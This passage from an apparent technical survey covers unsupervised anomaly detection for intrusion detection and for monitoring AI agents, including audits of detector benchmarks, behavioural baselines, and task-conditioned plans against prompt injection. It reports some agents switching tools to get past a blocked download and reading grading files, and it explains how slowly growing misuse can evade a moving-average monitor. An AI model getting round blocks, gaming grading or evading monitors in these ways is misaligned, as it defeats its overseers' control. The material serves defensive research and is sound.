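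Kairos (2024) scores individual events. It keeps a numerical memory for each node and updates it as events occur. For each new event, a neural network combines the memories of the event's two nodes and their neighbours to predict the event's type. The anomaly score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the event's actual type. If it gives probabilities of 0.9 to the start, 0.8 to the read and 0.02 to the send in the new graph, the scores are 0.11, 0.22 and 3.9, so the send is the most anomalous event.

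Kairos next groups events into 15-minute windows. It links windows that share rare, suspicious nodes and combines their scores, so an attack spread over several hours can still get a high combined score. Finally, it extracts a small graph of closely connected high-scoring events for an analyst to read.

The prediction target limits what Kairos can detect. The score measures how surprising the type of event is, given the two nodes, and doesn't directly measure whether that process should have touched that file. If processes rarely do anything with configuration files except read them, the network may predict the read of `.aws/credentials` with a probability of 0.99. The event then scores 0.01, although reading that file is the first step of the theft.

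Some harmless events also score high. Zheng, He and colleagues observe that rare event types, such as starting a program, can have larger errors than common ones, such as reads, even in normal operation, so they compare each event only with others of its type. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) attributes false alarms to detectors that learn patterns of connections without tying them to a program's identity. A file reader such as `cat` and a web server such as `nginx` are both processes, but they should behave very differently. Knowing the program's identity helps less with agents, because `python3` can legitimately behave like either.

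### Velox

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, tested how much of this complexity is necessary. They rebuilt eight published systems, including Kairos, in one framework, then removed and recombined parts. The resulting detector, Velox, has no graph neural network. It uses Word2Vec to convert each node's path, command line or address into a vector, passes the vectors through a single linear layer and predicts each event's type with a small network. As in Kairos, the prediction error is the event's anomaly score, and each node takes the highest score among its events.

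The data came from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which attackers broke into monitored computers. *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine data sets: three hosts (CADETS, THEIA and CLEARSCOPE) from each of two exercises, E3 and E5, and three Windows hosts from a third exercise, OpTC. None involved AI agents. Training used only benign activity.

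The main measure was attack detection precision (ADP), the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks detected against precision. Nodes are ranked from the most to the least anomalous, and an attack counts as detected once at least one of its nodes has appeared going down the list. Suppose there are two attacks. The top node belongs to the first, the next three are benign and the fifth belongs to the second. Half the attacks are detected at a precision of 1 and both at a precision of 2/5, so the ADP is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7.

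Velox matched or beat the complex systems on five of seven DARPA data sets. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) reports near-perfect ADP on CADETS E3 for both Velox and Orthrus, which adds a memory and a graph neural network. Velox needed far less time and memory than Orthrus.

However, the headline result used the best of five runs for each system, and according to the artifact appendix, retraining the same system can give a very different score. An operator gets one trained model and has no labelled attacks to identify the best run.

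### What remained after an audit

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined how the reported scores depend on this kind of choice. Neural networks train in repeated passes over the data, and the released code for Velox and Orthrus kept the version from the pass that scored best on the labelled test attacks. Moon and colleagues trained each system 40 times per host and compared that version with the one from the last pass, which can be chosen without labels. With the last-pass version, Velox's mean ADP fell from 0.755 to 0.423 on THEIA E3 and from 0.334 to 0.179 on CADETS E3.

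They then compared more systems using the last pass for each. The table gives mean ADP on three E3 hosts.

| System | CADETS | CLEARSCOPE | THEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velox | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Orthrus | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Kairos | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| NodLink | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Flash | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MAGIC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

No system leads on all three hosts, and many of the averages come from runs with very different scores. NodLink's five runs on CADETS, for example, ranged from 0.00 to 0.67. The comparison also used one configuration of each system rather than its best one. Velox reached an ADP of 1.00 on CADETS with a different file path encoding. The results still support the claim that a simple network can rival complex ones, but they don't show that any of these systems is reliably accurate.

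On THEIA, about 10 of Velox's 100 highest-ranked nodes belonged to an attack. An analyst working down the ranking would have had to check 443 nodes on average to find at least one from every attack, compared with 15,377 for Orthrus. On CLEARSCOPE, the analyst would have had to check 15 nodes with Orthrus and 47 with Velox.

Moon and colleagues also found an error in Velox's code. The network was supposed to receive only a node's own attributes, *x*. If a node was both the source and the destination of events in a batch, the code passed on (1 + 1/*d*)*x* instead, where *d* is the number of times it was a destination. This scaling gave the detector some information about nodes' connections, although it was supposed to use no graph structure. Correcting the error lowered the scores on CADETS, but the effect on THEIA was unclear for Word2Vec features. Bilot and Pasquier's conclusion that textual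 attributes alone were enough to detect the attacks so well now needs more support.

Some older scores depend even more on how researchers count detections and false alarms. ThreaTrace, another graph detector, raised 994 alarms on CADETS, but only seven were on nodes that its own labels marked as part of an attack, a precision of 0.7%. Its published scoring method credits labelled nodes within two steps of an alarm and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled node, which raises precision to 93.8%. For MAGIC, switching to another set of attack labels changed the precision of the same alarms from 94.4% to below 0.1%. Moon and colleagues do not say which labels are right, but Bilot and Pasquier checked the attacks by hand and counted only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per data set, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

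Detectors described as unsupervised can also use labels in training. *OCR-APT*, by Aly, Mansour and Youssef (2025), applies a one-class SVM to the output of a graph neural network and leaves out paths and addresses because attackers can change them. Aly and colleagues report an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. Moon and colleagues found that the code uses the identities of the attacks to set thresholds and determine when to stop training, so the score does not show how well the detector performs when trained without labels. MAGIC likewise removes events connected to labelled attack nodes when preparing its training data.

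### A list of known programs

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tried a simpler method than Velox. They listed the executable names and paths seen in training and treated any others as signs of an attack. On four DARPA E3 data sets, this method matched or beat their selection of learned detectors on key measures at a fixed threshold.

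Guerra and colleagues also built Theseus, a larger graph model, to see whether extra capacity would help. It clearly outperformed the other learned systems only on THEIA, the data set with the most complete and varied descriptions of processes and files. Their comparison is not strictly unsupervised, because they used some labelled attacks to choose which version of each network to keep, though not to set thresholds.

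The list's success probably reflects the data more than how attackers behave in general. Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found synthetic background activity and conspicuous attacks in the DARPA collections, both of which make unfamiliar names unusually informative. On an agent's machine, the same list would raise false alarms when the agent installs a package or compiles a program, because this routine work involves running executables with new paths. It would also miss a malicious Python script, which runs under the familiar name `python3`.

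### BETH

BETH avoids one weakness of the DARPA data by recording a real attacker instead of an exercise. Highnam, Arulkumaran and colleagues published the dataset in 2021, with over 8 million records collected from honeypots, which are machines set up to attract intruders. The honeypots were cloud hosts and ran no AI agents. An eBPF sensor recorded process events and network traffic, mainly DNS lookups.

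The process records used in most later work come from 13 hosts, with eight for training, four for validation and one for testing. Each event has two labels. "Evil" marks events that clearly belong to an attack, and "sus" marks unusual events that an analyst should check. All the evil events are on the test host, so the training data is almost entirely benign, although 0.02% of its events are labelled sus.

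Highnam and colleagues compared four unsupervised detectors: an isolation forest, a one-class SVM, a variational autoencoder and robust covariance, which fits an ellipse around the bulk of the data. The isolation forest did best, with an AUROC of 0.850. Later researchers combined a graph neural network with an isolation forest and reached 0.951 on events labelled "evil" and 0.932 on events labelled "sus".

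Those detectors learn from a fixed training set. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection on cybersecurity data streams*, Eremin (2025) tested ten algorithms that update with every event, which suits a system whose normal behaviour keeps changing. He used default settings and left out the programs' arguments. He ran each algorithm with the training events in their original order and again with them sorted by time and host, in both cases with and without the parent process's name. The ranges below cover these variations.

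| Algorithm | Basis of the score | AUROC, evil | AUROC, sus |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitNet | Reconstruction error of many small autoencoders | 0.93–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| RS-Hash | Rarity in randomly chosen groups of features | 0.96–0.97 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Storm | Distance from recent events | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| xStream | Density in random projections of the data | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Incremental local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby events | 0.71–0.98 | 0.66–0.95 |
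| Isolation forest on a sliding window | Path length | 0.68–0.72 | 0.67–0.71 |
| One-class SVM | Side of the boundary | 0.57–0.71 | 0.73–0.77 |
| LODA | Rarity in one-dimensional histograms | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Half-space trees | Number of earlier events in the same region | 0.04–0.22 | 0.08–0.24 |
| Robust random cut forest | Effect of an event on random trees | 0.04–0.05 | 0.09 |

KitNet was also fast enough for live use. It processed all 952,111 training and test events in about three to five minutes on a desktop processor. Eremin attributes its accuracy partly to the almost clean training data and expects it to do worse when trained on data that contains attacks.

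Changing the order of the training events and adding the parent's name as a feature changed some results considerably. The incremental local outlier factor scored 0.98 on evil events with the parent's name and the original order, but 0.71 without the name and with sorted events. Sorting improved KitNet's detection of evil events but worsened its detection of sus events. An operator without labels could not have known which version to choose.

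Three algorithms ranked attacks as more normal than benign events. Eremin notes that reversing their scores would give an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, but an operator would need labelled attacks to know to reverse them. The test data may explain the failure, because about 84% of the process events on the test host belong to the attack and the algorithms kept learning while they scored them. An algorithm that adapts quickly would soon have a baseline made up mostly of attack events, so it would score benign events as more anomalous.

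### One attacked host

The test data contains 188,967 events, but they all come from one host with one intrusion. Events from the same intrusion resemble one another, so they aren't independent tests of a detector. For example, if the attacker's processes all ran under a user account that was absent from training, a detector could separate nearly all of them by user ID alone. It would have an excellent AUROC but might miss an attacker who used an account seen in training.

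A detector that catches one attack out of one has a recall of 100% on the test, but at 95% confidence its true recall could be as low as 5%. To support a claim of at least 90% recall at the same confidence, it would have to catch 29 independent attacks without a miss. Eremin averaged five runs with different random seeds, and KitNet's scores barely varied, which rules out a lucky seed but doesn't show how well KitNet would detect a different attack.

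The false positive rate has a similar limitation, because every benign event in the test comes from the same machine. The four validation hosts contain no attacks and could have shown how often a detector raises false alarms on other machines, but Eremin did not use them.

A honeypot also has no legitimate users, so its benign activity is mostly routine work by the operating system and its services, which is close to ideal for building a baseline. Agents' ordinary work varies far more, so even KitNet's AUROC of 0.99 on BETH gives little indication of how many harmless actions it would flag on an agent's machine.

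## Defining normal behaviour for an agent

A web server runs the same code for every request, so a few days of recording may capture most of what it will ever do. A coding agent may write a new program for one task, install a package for the next, and do the first task differently if asked to repeat it. Two security vendors have argued that this variability undermines baselines for agents, one more strongly than the other.

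### The case against a baseline

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), writing for Sysdig in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, compare agents to human users and say that this complicates baselines. A conventional program's code limits what it can do, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every interaction. In one session they captured, an agent went through five rounds of model reply and shell command in ten seconds, making 64 `execve` calls. They still call behavioural profiling promising, but the rules they wrote for Sysdig's customers instead detect four fixed behaviours, such as reading sensitive files or starting an agent with its safety controls off.

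Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, calls baselines for agents a "category error". He writes for ARMO, which sells security software for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. He argues that a baseline needs a stable identity, stable network destinations, a workload that rarely changes and predictable behaviour. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which it replaces often. If a detector needs 24 hours to learn a baseline and the average pod lasts four hours, the detector never finishes learning.

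That arithmetic is correct for a detector that starts again with every pod, but it applies equally to a web server in the same pods. ARMO's own product avoids the problem by attaching a profile to the Deployment, the Kubernetes object that manages a set of interchangeable pods, so a new pod inherits the profile built from earlier ones. That profile is itself a baseline, and Ben Naim's main example depends on one. A support agent normally reads a table of tickets and posts summaries to an internal dashboard, until a prompt injection makes it read a table of customers' personal data and post the results to an outside address. ARMO's detector flags this because both actions are new for that Deployment. His argument works against baselines for single pods, and against detectors that record "database read" without recording which table. The more general objection is that agents' behaviour varies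 with every prompt, and several researchers have measured how much.

Security staff are split on how well their organisations maintain baselines for agents. In a survey for the security vendor Abnormal AI's 2026 report, nearly half of respondents rated their organisations not at all effective at this, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports these figures without a sample size. The ratings are self-assessments, so they measure respondents' confidence rather than how well their organisations detect anomalies.

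### How far agents repeat themselves

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the system calls of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 77 tasks, with three runs per task for each of three models. They reduced each run to the commands it ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. For each of these kinds of resource, the similarity of runs *a* and *b* is

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*)) / Σ max(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*)),

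where *pₐ*(*r*) is the share of run *a*'s uses of that kind that went to resource *r*. If one run makes five-sixths of its connections to one host and the rest to another, while a second run splits its connections equally between the two, the similarity is 0.5.

With GPT-5.6 Terra, the three runs of a task had an average similarity of 0.60, while sets of three that mixed runs of two tasks averaged 0.30. Each mixed set still contains one pair from the same task, so runs of different tasks probably had an average similarity of only about 0.15. Across all three models, the unmixed sets were more similar than the mixed ones in 92.2% of comparisons. The test was fairly easy, because Bühler and colleagues paired each task with the one whose instructions differed from it most.

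Individual runs could still depart from the pattern. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The commands in two of the runs had a similarity of 0.67. The third run tried web search engines and a script that the other two did not use, and its commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of either. All three runs passed the task's tests. A detector trained on the first two might well have raised a false alarm on the third.

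Narrower agents behave more regularly. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model with ten simulated tools and no shell. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. On a scale where 1 means identical, tool order scored 0.87 and arguments scored 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the scores were 0.79 for tool order and 0.52 for arguments. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, so an alarm on every new argument would mostly report harmless variation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and real tools would add more variation.

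The amount of activity is harder to predict. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents' use of memory and processors, found that demand varied 20-fold across tasks but only 1.8-fold across runs of the same task. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), however, found that ten runs of one prompt on the same code left "wildly different footprints" in tokens used, and that the number of files read varied even more.

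Together, these results contradict the claim that agents have no usable baseline. They better support a baseline built from the kinds of resource an agent uses on a known task than one built from exact counts or arguments. However, the experiments repeated identical prompts from identical starting points, which real users rarely do, so a production baseline would have to cover a wider range of behaviour.

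### Ordinary agents and rules written for attackers

A detector can judge agents by existing ideas of suspicious behaviour instead of learning what they do. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that over seven days in June 2026, the security company's hand-written rules blocked activity by coding agents on customers' Windows machines. The agents included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

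Sophos counted hits by the number of distinct machines. Rules against credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits, and rules against suspicious execution accounted for 28.8%. Other rules silently record activity without blocking it. The largest groups among their hits were defence evasion (38.5%) and communication with a remote controller (34.0%).

| Rule | What it looks for | What the agent was doing |
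|---|---|---|
| Creds_3b | A process decrypting browser credentials | Claude Code was automating a browser through an add-on called GStack |
| Creds_6a, Creds_2d | Python programs reaching stored credentials | In one case, Claude closed browser processes and ran a script that accessed browser data |
| Exec_16a | PowerShell text formatted to hide its meaning | Agents generated commands with similar formatting |
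| Lateral_1b, Exec_5a | Downloads through the Windows utilities `certutil` and `bitsadmin` | Codex was fetching an installer from python.org |
| Persist_2a | Writing to the folder of programs that start with Windows | Cursor was saving a script there |

Creds_3b accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits and Creds_6a for 36.2%. In the download case, Sophos blocked several attempts with `certutil`, and Codex switched to `bitsadmin` about ten minutes after the first one. Such persistence makes agents look hostile because human intruders also change tools when blocked, while simple scripts usually don't.

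The figures are shares of hits, and Sophos doesn't give the number of machines or sessions, so they can't be used to work out how often an ordinary agent session triggers a rule. Some of the hits may also not have been harmless. Sophos considers the GStack case almost certainly benign but could not establish what Cursor's startup script was for. It wants some of the rules to keep firing whoever triggers them, and it describes the data as a short first look.

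These were fixed rules, but a baseline learned from people's work on the same desktops would probably have similar trouble. A baseline learned from agents can instead miss attacks. If enough of those agents decrypt browser credentials while automating a browser, the detector will treat the same action as normal when an agent is stealing the credentials.

### One baseline or several

The designer has to decide which past sessions a new one should resemble.

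| Baseline | What it pools | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Per host | Everything on the machine | A developer's own work and other programs blur the agent's habits |
| Per agent | All tasks given to one agent | A general-purpose agent has a very broad range |
| Per role | All agents that do the same job | An agent with unusual duties looks anomalous |
| Per task type | All sessions with the same kind of task | Each type may have few sessions |

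Dividing sessions into narrower groups makes each group's baseline tighter but leaves less data to estimate it. If 10,000 sessions fall into 50 task types, each type has 200 on average, and the rarer types may have only a handful.

A detector can also compare an agent with its own past or with its peers. Comparing an agent with its own past reveals a change even if the new behaviour is common elsewhere, but it helps little if the agent is new or has misbehaved since its first day. A peer baseline covers both cases, provided the peers do the same work. It can also help explain a sudden change. If 40 agents start contacting a new address on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause, whereas one agent doing so alone deserves more attention. But if a tampered package reaches all 40, its behaviour will look normal among them. ARMO's profile is a peer baseline, since it pools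 the pods of one Deployment, but Ben Naim gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

### Conditioning on the declared task

An unconditional baseline estimates *p*(events), the probability of the recorded events across all work. A conditional one estimates *p*(events | task), their probability given what the agent was supposed to be doing. The two are related by

*p*(events) = Σ *p*(task) × *p*(events | task),

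with the sum running over all tasks.

A hypothetical firm has recorded 10,000 sessions, all benign. A deployment agent, which releases software to servers, ran 2,000 of them and read a credentials file in 1,800. A documentation agent ran the other 8,000 and read the file in eight. The anomaly score is −ln *p*.

| Baseline | Probability of reading the file | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions together | 0.181 | 1.7 |
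| Deployment | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Documentation | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The pooled baseline gives the read a score of 1.7 whichever agent makes it, so any threshold low enough to flag the documentation agent would also flag nine in ten deployment sessions. With the conditional baseline, a threshold of 5 flags the documentation agent but not the deployment agent. Designers can also condition detectors that don't compute probabilities on the task, for example by training one isolation forest per task type or giving an autoencoder the task as an extra input.

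If someone hijacks the deployment agent, the read still scores only 0.1, so the baseline would need another feature, such as where the agent sent data afterwards. Typical benign and malicious sessions in ACE look alike, but King and colleagues compared sessions pooled across tasks, so the overlap within a single task type could be smaller or larger.

A wrong or uncertain task label also weakens the method. If a classifier assigns a 95% probability to a session being documentation work and 5% to it being a deployment, the probability of the read becomes 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.046. The score falls from 6.9 to 3.1, below the threshold. The label should therefore come from whoever assigns the task, and the launcher should lock it before the agent reads any outside material. A detector that infers the task from the events could mistake a hijacked documentation agent for a deployment agent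 and score its actions as normal.

New task types need a fallback. A common one mixes the type's own record with the overall average:

*p*(*e* | *t*) = (*n*(*e*, *t*) + *m* *p*(*e*)) / (*n*(*t*) + *m*),

where *n*(*t*) is the number of sessions of type *t*, *n*(*e*, *t*) is the number of those that contain event *e*, and *m* sets how much weight the average gets. With *m* = 10, a type with 20 sessions and no credentials reads gives the read a probability of 0.06 and a score of 2.8. For the documentation agent, with its 8,000 sessions, the score barely changes, at 6.7. The fallback prevents an alarm on every new event in a new kind of work, but it also means that the detector is weak there until more sessions accumulate.

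*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a version of conditioning that needs no past sessions. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan of the tools and arguments the task should need. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Because the planning model never reads what the tools return, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the plan.

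Shavit compared the plan with two baselines of past behaviour, using simulated users assembled from logged tool calls in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. One baseline came from each user's earlier sessions and the other from earlier calls in the current session. Both described how often the agent used each tool, how much the arguments varied, and the timing of the calls. The table shows the share of affected calls that each method flagged at a false positive rate of 5%, at which random guessing would also flag 5%.

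| What changed | User's earlier sessions | Earlier in the same session | Plan for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person took over | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| The user's tasks shifted gradually | 13% | 15% | 5% |
| Injected instructions hijacked the agent | 7% | 11% | 76% |

The plan did far better against hijacking, because the injected calls did not fit the request. It was useless against a change of user, because the new person's requests produced new plans to match. A conditional baseline can show that an agent's actions don't match its task, but not that the task itself is suspicious. The comparison with earlier calls also needed long sessions. It had some power at about 51 calls per session but was close to chance at about 20.

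Plans also cause false alarms, since at least 15% of benign tasks in the full benchmark needed a tool that the plan had left out. The attacked runs came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Shavit tried a newer model without any defence, it followed none of 20 injections. These results cover only tool calls. A plan for host events would have to list every library and temporary file that a test runner opens, which seems much harder to write in advance.

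Outside security products, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a work on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, also defines expected behaviour as a conditional probability. One expert interviewed for it considered anomaly detection the best available way to find unfamiliar threats, but warned that a sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal activity. According to the interviews, hand-made signatures have historically worked better in cybersecurity than automated anomaly flags.

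### Learning a workflow from benign tool calls

*TraceAegis* learns a baseline for agents that follow a fixed workflow. Its test cases were a clinic agent that directs patients to departments and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. It trains only on benign traces of tool calls, so it is unsupervised in the benign-only sense.

The method first arranges the tools in levels by the order in which they appear. Tools that can swap places share a level. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the clinic agent may consult either first. The method splits such a trace into two units, one ending in each department, so the order of the visits no longer matters. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain leading to orthopaedics. For a new trace, the detector checks whether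 each unit occurred in training and then whether its conditions hold. A familiar sequence that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist passes the first check but fails the second.

The benchmark has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain unseen sequences, and half contain familiar sequences that make no sense in context. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the F1 score was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 when the same model judged the traces directly. With the smaller Gemma 3, the scores fell to 0.814 and 0.739. Without the levels, DeepSeek-V3's score for the clinic dropped to 0.756, because the summarised rules merged several kinds of visit.

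DeepSeek-V3's precision, recall and accuracy for the clinic are consistent with a test on equal numbers of benign and abnormal traces, in which about 3% of the benign traces raised an alarm. If only 0.5% of traces were abnormal, precision would drop to about 13%. In a separate trial on a company's vulnerability-detection agent, the method caught 132 of 140 disturbances planted in the sequence of steps. That agent also had a fixed workflow, with five stages from collecting context to writing a report.

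This is good evidence that a narrow agent has a learnable baseline. It is much weaker evidence for a coding agent with a shell, because that agent does much of its work through one tool, so the order of its tool calls is less informative. The traces also contain no host events, so a tampered tool that returned the expected answer while stealing a file would look normal.

### Matching a plan to its task

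*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tried a more general approach on agents' plans, which are lists of steps in words or tool calls. A pretrained language model converted each step into an embedding, and Advani averaged the embeddings to get one vector per plan. Standard detectors trained on benign plans did badly: a variational autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.69, a one-class SVM 0.55 and an isolation forest 0.53.

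The test set contained 1,000 good plans and 836 into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. Flagging every plan would give an F1 score of about 0.63, and two of the three detectors scored lower than that. Advani blames the averaging. Replacing one step in a ten-step plan moves the average by only a tenth of the distance between the old step and the new one, which is easily lost among the differences between ordinary plans. The detectors also had no information about the task. "Search for new applications to download" is a reasonable step for some requests but not for one about telephone roaming charges.

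Advani's own model, Trajectory Guard, encodes the task and the ordered steps separately. It trains on benign pairs of task and plan with the combined loss

*L* = *L*match + 0.5 × *L*rebuild.

The first term, matching, is small when a task's encoding is closer to its own plan than to the other plans in the same training batch. The second, reconstruction, is the error in reconstructing the steps. On the validation data, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75 and the two together 0.92. The gain from adding matching supports conditioning on the task, although the model, unlike the standard detectors, also keeps the order of steps.

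Advani trained without attack labels but used artificial anomalies to choose the model and its threshold, so the result is not strictly unsupervised. Recall was 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside collections of failed or attacked agent runs, but neither included benign runs, so false alarms could not be measured on them. The F1 score fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. A host log has thousands of events, so the method would need considerable changes to handle it.

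### How baselines go bad

A learning period can be too short even if it lasts for weeks, because the number of sessions matters more than the number of days. A harmless activity that occurs in 1% of sessions has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in *n* sessions, so it takes 299 sessions to reach a 95% chance. An agent that runs five times a day needs about two months to complete that many, and its logs may still not include a job that runs only at the end of the quarter.

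Attacks in the training data lower the scores of later attacks. If 40 of the 8,000 documentation sessions in the earlier example had been undetected thefts, the read would have a probability of 0.006 and a score of 5.1, barely above the threshold. Finer baselines are more vulnerable because each is fitted to fewer sessions. With only 200 documentation sessions, the same 40 thefts would raise the probability to at least 0.2 and lower the score to 1.6. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of sessions and refitting the baseline would discard only two of the 200.

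Selecting successful sessions for training doesn't guarantee clean data. Bühler and colleagues examined tasks on which all three runs had passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading. A baseline trained on those runs would treat reading the grading files as normal. Running known tasks in a sealed environment keeps attackers out but does not stop the agent from misbehaving unprompted, so someone also has to review the recordings.

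Drift often starts with a change by the operator. A new model may work at a different pace or choose other tools. In Bühler and colleagues' experiments, the median task took 103 seconds with GPT-5.6 Terra and 413 seconds with GLM-5.3 Flash in the same agent software. A new tool brings new programs and addresses, and a revised system prompt can change behaviour without any change to the code. During a gradual release, old and new versions run side by side, so two patterns are normal at once. Including the model, tool and prompt versions in the condition separates them. The operator can also run a fixed set of tasks on the new version before release to get a first baseline, though only for those tasks.

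### Updating without absorbing misuse

A simple policy is to freeze the baseline and retrain it after each release. This prevents slow misuse from changing the baseline, but false alarms accumulate as users bring new kinds of work. A sliding window, such as the latest 5,000 sessions, adapts automatically but drops old behaviour, including legitimate jobs that happen rarely. In *TraceAegis*, new traces can add relations between tools but cannot remove any, so a relation learned from an attack remains until someone deletes the trace and retrains.

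Many detectors update a running average after every session:

*μ* ← (1 − *α*)*μ* + *αx*,

where *x* is the new value, *μ* is the average and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.01, the average moves halfway to a new level in 69 sessions.

Misuse that grows gradually can stay below the alarm threshold. If *x* grows by *d* per session, the gap between *x* and the average settles at *d*/*α*. A detector might raise an alarm when an agent reads over 50 more files in a session than its average. A hijacked agent that raises its count by two files every five sessions (*d* = 0.4) keeps the gap below 40. After 1,000 sessions, it is reading 400 extra files per session and has never triggered an alarm. Ben Naim describes a similar danger in agents with persistent memory, which an attacker can corrupt over days or weeks through interactions that each look normal, though he reports no measured case.

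Skipping the update whenever a session triggers an alarm does not help here, because no session triggers one. It can also make alarms continue indefinitely. If a new test framework makes every session read 60 more files, every session triggers an alarm, so the average never adjusts.

Keeping the original baseline alongside the moving one helps detect gradual changes that the moving baseline absorbs. In the gradual case, the agent exceeds the original average by more than 50 files at session 126. Comparison with the original baseline will also flag legitimate growth, so someone has to decide when to replace it. That decision is easier if the record shows which release, tool or task caused the change, and if other agents doing the same work changed at the same time.

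## Setting thresholds and raising alarms early

The detectors described so far give each window or session a score, and an operator must decide how high a score triggers an alert. With labelled attacks, the operator could choose the threshold that best balances missed attacks against false alerts. With only benign sessions, the operator can estimate how many false alerts a threshold would cause, but not how many attacks it would catch.

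### Thresholds from benign scores

The simplest threshold is a high quantile of the scores for benign sessions that the detector did not train on. If the operator scores 1,000 such sessions and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, about 1% of similar future sessions should score above it. Reusing the training sessions would usually make the threshold too low, because a detector fits the data it learned from better than new data.

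This estimate is rough because it depends on only ten sessions. The true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, which means 50 to 170 false alerts a day at 10,000 sessions a day. If the 1,000 sessions are unlabelled, undetected attacks may be among the highest-scoring ones and raise the threshold, making similar attacks more likely to fall below it.

A fixed alert budget limits the number of alerts to what reviewers have time to examine. If a team can examine 20 alerts a day and its agents run 10,000 sessions, it examines the 20 with the highest scores. This makes the workload predictable, but the number of alerts no longer depends on how much is wrong. The team examines 20 sessions even on a day without attacks, and if a tampered package affects 200 sessions in one day, at least 180 of them go unexamined. A fixed threshold might have produced far more alerts than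 usual that day, which would itself have been a warning. Ranking a whole day's sessions also means waiting until the day ends. To get alerts sooner, the team can set its threshold at the score that 0.2% of recent sessions exceeded.

A very low false positive rate needs more benign data than most operators have. With 1,000 sessions, no quantile can distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Extreme-value fitting deals with this by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it beyond them. The operator picks a fairly high score *u*, notes the share *p* of benign sessions that exceed it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they do. For a target false positive rate *F*, the threshold is

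*u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × ((*p*/*F*)^*ξ* − 1),

where *σ* describes the spread of the high scores and *ξ* describes how slowly they thin out.

Suppose 2% of benign sessions score above 6, and the fit gives *σ* = 1 and *ξ* = 0.1. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 6 + 10 × (200^0.1 − 1), or about 13. If *ξ* is 0.3 instead, the threshold rises to 19. A modest error in the fit can therefore make the detector much noisier or much less sensitive than the operator intended. The method also assumes that the tail of the score distribution continues smoothly beyond the highest recorded score. That is doubtful for agents, since a rare but legitimate job, such as compiling an operating system, may score far above everything else.

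All three methods need recalibration when drift changes what is normal. None of them can reveal that most attacks score below the threshold.

### False alerts when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection on ordinary computers in 1999, and again in a longer journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He derived it from Bayes' theorem, which gives the earlier formula for precision, *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*), where *π* is prevalence, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate.

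If 10 of 10,000 agent sessions contain an attack, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9 of the attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 8%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 15%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or nine false alerts across all the sessions.

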